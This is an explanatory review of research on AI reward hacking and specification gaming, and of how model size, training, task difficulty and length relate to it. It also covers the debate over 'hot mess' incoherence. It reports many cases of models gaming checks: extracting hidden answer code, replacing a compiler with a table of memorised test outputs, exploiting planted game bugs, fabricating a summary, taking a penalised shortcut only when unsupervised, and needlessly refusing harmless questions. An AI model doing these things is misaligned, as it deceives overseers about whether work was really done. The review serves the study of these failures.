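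Yao and colleagues also added ambiguous questions, for which the reference was an answer with a brief safety note. This raised the hacking rate; with the answer-aware reward, it went from 25.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model and from 11.9% to 15.8% for the largest. The outcome-only reward directly encourages the wrong behaviour by scoring refusals of ambiguous questions higher than answers, but the rate rose even with the answer-aware reward, which doesn't do this. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase more to the rewards than to the difficulty of the questions. However, they added ambiguous questions to both the training set and the test set, so the higher rates could reflect a harder test as well as worse training.

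Their comparison of sizes has a smaller flaw. They stored only the 2-billion model's parameters at lower precision during the first stage of training, which might have made the smallest model look worse. This difference can't explain why the rate kept falling above 4 billion parameters.

### A longer reward that did worse

The keyword check was meant to make a model base its answer on the picture. It adds points when the response mentions things on a prepared list of what the picture shows (19 items on average) and subtracts points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. A model can earn the extra points by naming objects without using them to answer the question.

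With this check, hacking rates were 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher at every size than with the answer-aware reward alone. Each difference is only 7 to 11 responses, but the result is more convincing because all four models moved in the same direction. The longer reward covered one more thing the designers cared about, but measured it badly.

Yao and colleagues then replaced keyword matching with a vision-language model that checked the evidence. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, and they conclude that whether a check helps depends on how reliable it is. This is plausible, but the test used questions about charts instead of the safety questions, so the task changed along with the checker. The same model also served as the study's judge, so the trained models may have learned to give answers that it scores well.

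### What a larger model can gain

The outcome-only reward is flawed, but it still strongly rewards correct decisions. The training set contained 415 harmless and 234 dangerous questions. Always deciding correctly would earn an average of about 2 points for the decisions, compared with about 0.1 for always refusing. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart does best by refusing whenever it estimates the chance of danger at more than one in three. It then refuses many harmless questions, which the judge counts as hacking. A larger model that understands the pictures better can avoid those refusals and earn more reward.

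In the highway task, an agent earns more reward by stopping the car than by merging skilfully, so getting better at earning reward makes its behaviour worse. In the picture task, getting better at earning reward leads to better decisions.

This explanation is an inference from the reward formulas, but another experiment by Yao and colleagues offers some support. They designed an extreme reward that gives 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, whatever the question, and much less for anything else. Recognising a harmless question does not help a model score higher under this reward. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using three reinforcement-learning algorithms, which differ in how they compare a model's sampled responses and how they limit each update.

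With the algorithm GRPO, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% at all three sizes. With RLOO it stayed at 67% to 68%, and the share of responses to harmless questions that became worse after training rose from 79.5% for the smallest model to 86.1% for the largest. Larger models clearly did better only with DAPO, where the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5%. Yao and colleagues suggest that DAPO's way of limiting updates helps larger models keep their responses varied, but they don't test this. The effect of size on gaming can therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the reward.

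### Starting from scratch or from a trained model

The two studies also differ in what the models had learned before reinforcement learning began. Pan and colleagues' agents had to learn their tasks from the flawed reward. Yao and colleagues' models had already learned a great deal about language and pictures and been trained on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning also penalised them for moving far from their initial behaviour. Larger models may have started with better behaviour and kept more of it.

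If pretraining alone explained the difference, larger pretrained models should also game the objective less in other tasks. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) partly tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They adapted a set of small grid games, originally built for safety research, so that language models could play them as text. Each game has a reward that the agent sees, and some also have a different, hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. A program calculates both.

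Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Training raised that reward without improving the hidden one across the range of sizes. They attribute this failure to the models' initial competence, which lets them find a rewarding strategy quickly and settle on it before trying a safer one. Pretraining could therefore make gaming more likely in some tasks. However, the researchers' budget allowed them to repeat the 14-billion-parameter model's runs only in games where the visible reward was correct.

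Earlier work on learned rewards also does not clearly show whether larger models game a flawed objective more. Gao and colleagues found that language models of two sizes exploited a reward model to nearly the same extent.

### What counts as gaming

Pan and colleagues measured gaming by how far the true reward fell, which they could calculate exactly in the simulation. A more competent agent would normally earn more true reward, so if the reward falls as networks grow, that is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

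Yao and colleagues' measure is weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because their judge counts unnecessary refusals, generic answers and irrelevant replies as hacking. A small model may give such responses because it misreads the picture, and a more competent model would misread fewer pictures even if it were just as likely to exploit the reward. Some of the fall from 42.6% to 18.3% may therefore reflect fewer ordinary errors.

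A second measure partly deals with this by counting hacking only among responses that the training reward scored higher than the same model's response before reinforcement learning. In several settings, at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, hacking was more common among these responses than overall. Reinforcement learning was therefore rewarding bad responses, and the models hadn't simply kept their old faults. This is good evidence that gaming happened at both sizes, but it doesn't show how much of any difference between them comes from gaming rather than error.

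The judge model may be wrong too. Yao and colleagues used it because people could not rate thousands of responses from hundreds of training checkpoints, and they acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates. It belongs to the same family as the models it judged, so it might also be biased toward the style of the larger ones. Human ratings of a sample of responses from each model size would help check this.

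### Same size, different training

Researchers can rule out size as the cause by comparing two models with the same number of parameters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs of publicly available models. In each pair, the developers made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning, mainly to improve its reasoning on problems such as mathematics and coding.

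The researchers tested the models in eight settings, each of which let a model score well by doing something unwanted. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. An automatic check tested only whether the answer was in the right format, so a model could pass by making up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In the coding settings, one of the tests expected a wrong result, and a model gamed the task if its program passed that test too.

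The model with the extra training gamed more often in all four pairs. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170% (a rise from 20% of attempts to 30%, for example, is a 50% increase). Averaged across the pairs, gaming rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings.

Neither a larger model nor a different task can explain these increases. Training-set size was not strictly constant, because the extra training exposed the models to more examples. But the increase was larger in coding, and the developers had trained the models on many coding problems, which suggests that the kind of training mattered. The most likely cause is the method and content of the later training, which none of the four properties describes.

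It is less clear how that training increases gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the models learned particular exploits because training had rewarded them, or whether learning to reason at length makes exploitation more likely in general. Some of the models without the extra training also struggled to make progress in the harder settings, so they may have gamed less because they never reached the exploit. The pair with the smallest increase is also an imperfect comparison, because its first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning and the later training also included a method that trains the model directly on preferences.

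*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an even larger difference between two models built on the same 671-billion-parameter network. In tasks such as analysing logs and repairing data, DeepSeek-V3 took a prohibited shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Because the models' training pipelines differed after pretraining, Thaman describes the result as strong evidence of an association, not as a test of reinforcement learning alone.

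Two Claude models in the same comparison took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. Thaman classes them as models trained with reinforcement learning as only one part of a broader safety training programme. This result is consistent with the idea that developers can train models to reason without making them game more, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

The version trained to reason sometimes does better. In a grid version of the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao tested two models with 235 billion parameters each, without telling them the goal. The one that reasons at length completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.4. The other scored −9.1, and only 22.0 even when the researchers told it to complete laps. The reasoning version evidently found the intended behaviour, which also scored well on the visible reward.

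Letting a model reason for longer on each task has a weaker effect on gaming than training it to reason. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six gamed more at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle the question

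In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

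| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Sol's high rate of cheating doesn't show that larger models game more, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) doesn't disclose how many parameters the model has or how much data it was trained on. The card describes only the kinds of training data and mentions reinforcement learning for reasoning. Sol could differ from earlier models in size, data, training method or all three, and METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also observed Sol cheating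 on tasks in internal use, and suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort is partly responsible.

OpenAI released two smaller models, Terra and Luna, alongside Sol. Testing all three on METR's tasks would be a better comparison, but it could isolate the effect of size only if OpenAI disclosed the models' sizes and how their training differed.

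## Do harder or longer tasks lead to more gaming?

Harder tasks usually lead to more gaming in experiments that keep the model fixed and change the task. The evidence on length is weaker, because longer tasks also tend to be harder and less thoroughly tested. Keeping the model fixed also lets researchers use models of undisclosed size.

Difficulty is how unlikely an agent is to succeed by honest means, and length is how many steps an honest solution takes. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that struggles also takes more steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. So if gaming were more common in long runs, difficulty could have caused both the length and the gaming.

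### Planting a way to cheat in simple games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text versions of familiar games. The agent can also open simulated computer files. One contains the answer, and another contains the game's source code, which has a deliberate bug. A program checks every action and records a hack if the agent opens the answer file or uses the bug, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards.

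The researchers made three games harder in five stages. In the last of them, the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles back into order.

| Game | Easiest version | Hardest version | Change in length | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 6 guesses | 2 guesses | Shorter | The game fills up short guesses with letters of the secret word |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks | 7 disks | Longer: at least 7 moves, then at least 127 | A large disk can go on a smaller one |
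| 15-puzzle | 5 random moves to undo | 50 random moves to undo | Usually longer | Any two neighbouring tiles can swap |

Five models (GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each played every version ten times. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. Ten runs give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so chance could explain some of the exceptions and some of the smaller increases.

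In Tower of Hanoi, either extra length or extra difficulty could explain an increase in gaming. Wordle separates the two better, because its hardest version allows the fewest turns. In one example from that version, the model read the source code, called the bug a cheat mechanism in its written reasoning, and decided to use it.

Roth and colleagues also made the answer file harder to find in Wordle, and the models hacked less. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened the file when the instructions gave its location, and never did when they had to look for it. Gaming therefore seems to depend on the difficulty of both the exploit and the honest solution.

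Opening a file isn't always cheating. The standard Wordle instructions don't forbid it, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might look out of curiosity. They think many of the hacks were deliberate because the models' reasoning often mentioned cheating and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't eliminate them.

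### More work with the same exploits

Thaman tested 13 models on standard and hard versions of tasks such as repairing data. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, misleading extra material and tighter limits on time and memory, but the tools and available exploits stayed the same. No model gamed the hard versions less than the standard ones. The change could be tiny for a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%), but chance is unlikely to explain a pattern this consistent across models. The hard versions also required more steps, so difficulty and length increased together.

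Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, suggest how difficulty might lead to gaming. Using everyday stories without cheating, they found a pattern of activity inside three language models that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it also grew stronger over the turns before a hack. Moderately weakening the pattern in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, reduced cheating, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone. Weakening it further made the agent read failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished runs with hacking from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may only indicate that the task is going badly.

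Harder tasks don't always lead to more gaming. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. One task has no useful pattern to learn, so an honest solution can do no better than chance, yet judges classified only 16.3% of its solutions as reward hacking. In another task, where some test examples nearly duplicate training examples, the rate was 72.5%. The first rate is low partly because of how the judges counted. Agents often read the correct test answers in that task, but the judges counted this as hacking only if the final solution benefited. Under Roth and colleagues' rule, opening the file of answers would have counted as hacking.

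A task's difficulty also depends on which model attempts it. Models that solved more of the coding problems in *EvilGenie* (2025) generally gamed less, but the results don't rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks. A large model might likewise game less than a small one on a given test because the test is easier for it, and game just as much on a test that is as hard for it as the first is for the small model. *EvilGenie* also found far more gaming on ambiguous problems, although only nine of its problems were ambiguous.

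### Longer programs and a wider gap

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied much longer tasks. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a reader for a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. An agent can see one set of tests and run them as often as it likes within its budget. The researchers keep a second set hidden and calculate

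Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

where each s is the share of tests that the finished program passes. In the database task, the visible tests check commands for selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them in a single query. The written specification requires both, so a correct program has a gap of zero.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every length, but the largest gaps were in the longest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten reaches or exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues call lines of code a coarse measure because some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways and some long ones divide into separate pieces.

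The number of visible tests hardly changed with program length, so longer programs had far fewer tests for their size. The last column below is calculated from the averages.

| Reference solution | Average lines of code | Average number of visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

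The gap may therefore have grown because the visible score covered less of what the designers wanted. Most of the shortest programs were also written in Python, while none of the longest were.

Zhao and colleagues partly tested the role of coverage by adding visible tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points in one database task but rose by 25 points for a C compiler, and it hardly changed in several other tasks. Better tests seem to help when an agent could write the correct program but had no incentive to, and they seem to do little when the program is too hard for the agent.

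### A gap without gaming

A wide gap between visible and held-out test scores can come from gaming or from incompetence. In the compiler task, one agent was plainly gaming. It computed the correct output for each visible test in advance and stored them all in a 2,900-line table. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher.

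In the database task, an agent wrote separate code for each command, and the pieces couldn't share information. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues write that this agent was not deliberately hacking. When they inspected programs by hand, they found failures of this kind much more often than deliberate exploits.

A gap between visible and held-out scores can appear even in a program that nobody optimised for the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The compiler was developed using a different set of tests, so the gap can't come from gaming SpecBench's. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a zero gap can reflect complete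 failure rather than an honest solution.

This ambiguity also affects the finding that more capable models had smaller gaps. Since almost every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap was roughly 100% minus the held-out score. The trend may reflect little more than capable models writing better programs.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, although the paper's abstract describes the models with larger gaps as smaller. Two models with the same number of parameters can get very different scores if one had better data or more training, so this isn't a finding about model size either. The researchers also ran some of the models through different coding software, which could have affected the gaps.

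### Longer runs on the same task

A longer run gives an agent more chances to cheat, even if it is no more likely to cheat at any given point. If it has a 5% chance of hacking in each game, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hack in ten games is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In real runs, the chance can change from game to game. When Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle with memory of the earlier ones, the models often needed several games to discover the hack and then kept using it.

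An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix kept the tasks fixed and increased the number of attempts to improve a program. The agents had to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured how fast a full model trained when it used the program. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that had improved was 26.4 percentage points higher on the visible score than on the hidden one. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The extra optimisation is the likely cause of the increase, since the tasks hadn't become longer or harder.

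Long tasks may also give agents more reason and more time to cheat. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Some exploits took more than 30 steps, which a short task might not have allowed. Agents attempted exploits in at least 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, but the tests prevented any exploit from earning a reward.

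### Large models in tiny worlds

Large language models have also attempted some of the smallest tasks in the field. Çağatan and Zhao adapted the grid games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) for language models. The grids are at most ten squares by ten, and an agent can move only up, down, left or right. In some games, the visible reward differs from the hidden score by design.

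One of these is a small version of the boat race. The designers want the boat to go clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score measures net clockwise progress. A boat can enter an arrow tile every second step by going around the track or by repeatedly stepping off a single tile and back on. Either way it earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, so the reward in this version favours neither racing nor cheating.

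Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, each using a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Both learned to move back and forth on the spot.

Çağatan and Zhao shortened the games from 100 steps to 50 and first tested language models without training them on the games. Their instructions stated neither the goal nor the reward, and the history the models received contained only past positions and moves. GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two squares and continued even after its written reasoning mentioned the repetition. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but a model that has no information about the reward can't be pursuing it in the way a trained agent does. GPT-5-mini's average reward was also only 9.4, well below the 25 points that 50 steps allow.

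Their training experiments are better evidence of gaming. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all scored low on both measures. After training on the visible reward, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points by moving back and forth, while their hidden scores ended near 0. The same exploit had appeared in networks a tiny fraction of their size. But the language models also differed in training method and had already been trained on a great deal of text, so this doesn't show that size has no effect.

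Comparing the two scores helps distinguish gaming from misunderstanding, but Çağatan and Zhao also had to examine the moves and the written reasoning.

| Game and model | Visible reward | Hidden score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | Completed laps |
| Boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | Did badly on both measures |
| Boat race, Qwen2.5-14B after training | About 22 | About 0 | Moved back and forth |
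| Off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 | Mistook the off-switch for an object to collect |

In the off-switch game, a tile on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of stopping the agent. The agent can avoid this by first pressing a button that disables the switch, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. The model's reasoning showed that it mistook the tile's letter for an item, walked onto the tile, and concluded after being stopped that it must have picked the item up. Its high hidden score therefore isn't good evidence that it was willing to let people turn it off.

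Misunderstanding can also look like gaming. In a game set on an island, some of the smaller trained models walked into the water, which ended the game early and avoided the penalty for further steps. They appeared to mistake the water for the goal. The visible and hidden scores are identical in this game, so the failure wasn't specification gaming.

A larger model may also learn a subtler way to game. In another gridworld, taking a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. After training, two of the three 7-billion-parameter models had a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model had about 40 and 25. The 15-point gap in both cases is what we would expect from an agent that takes the shortcut whenever it is unsupervised. Since reaching the goal is worth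 roughly 40 points after subtracting the points lost for steps, these averages suggest that the smaller models always took the shortcut and the larger one took it only when unsupervised. The larger model's hidden score was higher, but apparently because it had learned when it could take the shortcut without lowering its visible reward.

### Breadth remains untested

None of these experiments varied how many kinds of situation an agent must handle while keeping difficulty and length constant. Roth and colleagues' full benchmark contains 21 games, but an agent plays one kind at a time, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the game, not of broadening the task. Giving a Wordle player access to files broadens the task by adding actions, but those actions also create the opportunity to cheat. The studies that trained image networks on several tasks at once varied one part of breadth,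 but they measured resistance to attack rather than gaming. A broader task might give an agent more loopholes to find, or broader training might teach it more about what people want, and we can't tell from the existing experiments which effect is stronger.

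## Do simpler systems behave more consistently?

The evidence gives no general reason to think that simpler systems behave more consistently. Researchers asked to rank machines and living things tended to judge the more intelligent ones less coherent, but their rankings can't show what caused the difference. Direct measurements show that as models get larger, their errors become more consistent on easy questions and sometimes less consistent on hard ones. A system can also be consistently wrong, which makes its mistakes easier to exploit.

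### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the assumption that a very intelligent AI system would pursue a single goal relentlessly. He suggested that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. To test this, he recruited 14 people he knew who had or were working towards doctorates and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

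Four people listed well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, for a total of 60 entries. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he gave each of them the entries in a different random order. He then averaged the ranks.

Among machines, among living creatures and among institutions, those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. However, the raters often disagreed about coherence, though they agreed well about intelligence. They also ranked machines as far less coherent than living creatures of about the same judged intelligence, so intelligence can't be the only factor.

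The ranking of machines can't show whether small size, a narrow task, a short objective or the amount of training data makes a system coherent, because Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known models "of diverse capability". Such models usually differ in several of these properties at once, as a spam filter and a general-purpose chatbot do.

The wording of the question favours narrow systems too. It covered how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A filter that makes only one kind of decision is easy to describe as having one goal, even if it makes that decision badly. The question also didn't cover whether an entity gives the same result when it repeats a task, which is what consistency means here.

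Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests another explanation for its result. People may understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's, and so judge the crow less coherent even if it pursues its goals just as steadily.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced these opinions with measurements of repeated attempts. They divide a model's error into two parts:

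error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance ÷ Σ error

Both sums include all the questions in a test. A value of 0 means the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation.

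Their main results use a version based on KL divergence, but they found similar patterns with the Brier score, which is easier to calculate by hand. The Brier score represents each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others, and measures the squared distance from the right answer. The table applies it to four invented models that each answer the same question many times, where the right answer is A. The last column gives Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of right answers.

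| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% A, 80% B | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% | 0.36 |
| Large | 80% A, 20% B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.36 |
| Broken | 100% B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% | 1 |
| Guessing | 25% for each of four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% | 0.25 |

The small model's average answer is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.8)² = 1.28. The large model has a quarter of the small model's error, yet its error-incoherence is four times as high, and higher even than that of the model that guesses at random. Its answers are no more erratic than the small model's, since the two have the same variance and consistency score. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias is lower.

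Error-incoherence therefore describes the errors that remain, and a rise in it doesn't have to mean that a model has become less predictable.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on benchmarks including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes faults in real software. They collected at least 30 responses to each question or task. For the science questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those questions reflects some sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness between attempts.

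They first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found that error-incoherence was higher for questions with longer reasoning. This comparison keeps the model fixed but changes the questions, and those with longer reasoning were also harder. On GPQA, bias and variance both rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster. Model size seemed to matter little here. At a given reasoning length, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence, although the larger ones were more accurate.

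To rule out differences between questions, Hägele and colleagues then split each model's responses to the same question at the median reasoning length. The responses with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. The researchers found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

This comparison holds the model, the question and the reasoning setting fixed, but the researchers did not set the length of each response. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that, for many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, while a long chain can support more. If so, longer responses would vary more because of the questions, and this variation would not show that models become erratic as they reason.

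An experiment in which researchers changed the amount of reasoning also casts doubt on length as the cause. When they raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Companies don't publish exactly how these budgets work, so the test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of length. Still, it suggests that unusually long reasoning is partly a sign that a model is struggling, just as difficulty can explain why gaming is more common in long tasks.

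### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size by giving the same questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. The models share an architecture, but the comparison doesn't control for the amount or kind of training each one received.

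Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every difficulty group, while variance fell more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

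Simple arithmetic could explain part of this difference. Suppose a small model gets nine easy questions wrong 30% of the time and a tenth question wrong every time, always choosing the same wrong option for a given question. Its error-incoherence, measured with the Brier score, is 51%. If a larger model gets the nine questions wrong only 5% of the time but always misses the tenth, its error-incoherence is 29%, because most of its remaining error comes from the tenth question. On hard questions, a larger model may instead be usually right where the small model was usually wrong, which raises error-incoherence, as in the table.

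Results were also mixed in other model families. On the hardest questions in MMLU, a knowledge test, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.

### Models that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues isolated size better in an artificial task, for which they trained their own models. They used transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The models learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and a single lowest point, b:

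f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

A is a matrix that makes the function much steeper in some directions than in others. The training data contained 20,000 of the optimiser's paths, each 4,096 steps long. Every model learned the same task from the same data with the same short objective, which was to predict the optimiser's next step. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

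Larger models followed the right path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Small models eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which kept their variance down but is hardly an advantage of small size.

This result also doesn't show that small models are more consistent when they repeat a task. In the test, every model always chose the most probable next symbol, so it would take the same path whenever it started from the same point. The variance came from differences between starting points. All the models were narrow, and even the largest was tiny compared with Qwen3, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same trend in a general-purpose model.

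### Did the paper overstate its case?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, even though the incoherence of errors stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. On MMLU, it fell as Gemma 3 models grew in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. He first wrote that incoherence fell in almost every experiment, but softened this after a reader objected. He accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that errors become more incoherent as tasks get longer.

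His other main objection is to the word "incoherence". A model with almost no error could count as highly incoherent if most of that error was variance, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He argues that the paper relies on the ordinary meaning of the word when it predicts that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. He also points out that the small models in the optimiser task had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a goal that nobody intended. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

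The researchers accepted part of this. In one reply to RobertM, they said the term had caused confusion and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They now call the result about long tasks their most robust finding.

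In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers apologised for the blog post but defended the paper. He agreed that the broken model counts as coherent, but argued that the measure is meant to identify what kind of errors remain as models improve, however few there are. He also pointed out that two of the paper's three comparisons of intelligence and error-incoherence show a clear positive relationship. But those two are the survey, whose raters disagreed about coherence, and the optimiser task, which used very small models. They are weak support for a general claim about size, and "inconsistent" better describes the overall results.

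RobertM and the researchers also disagree about what the measurements imply for much more capable systems. The researcher who defended the paper thinks measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments, since the loss of small models has often predicted the loss of much larger ones. He adds that if a system were secretly pursuing a wrong goal, this would show up as bias. RobertM replies that such a system could behave well while anyone was measuring it. Tests with known right answers can't settle that disagreement, because they reveal only the errors a model makes during the test.

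### Why consistency isn't robustness

Inconsistent errors are often easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the small model in the table averaged 32 answers, its variance would fall from 0.32 to 0.01, but its squared bias would still be 1.28, so it would very consistently prefer the wrong answer. Averaging is also impractical when a system acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

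A consistent failure is especially useful to an opponent. The strategies that beat KataGo worked in game after game, so an attacker who found one could keep using it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin also failed consistently, and an opponent could have kept it from the coin just by moving the coin away from the end of the level.

Consistency can be a weakness. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in a game is often to act at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who chooses paper, but no opponent can expect to win more rounds than they lose against a player who chooses each option at random with equal probability.

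Random behaviour protects the player only because every option is equally good. Unpredictability doesn't protect a model that gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, because an attacker can keep asking. Ten independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore exploit an inconsistent system almost as reliably as one that fails every time.

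## How can an experiment vary the four properties separately?

An experiment can separate the four properties by testing combinations of settings that rarely occur together. Suppose a small system with a narrow task fails 10% of the time, a large system with a broad task fails 30% of the time, and nobody has tested the other two combinations. Each row of the table gives a different pair of invented failure rates for those two combinations.

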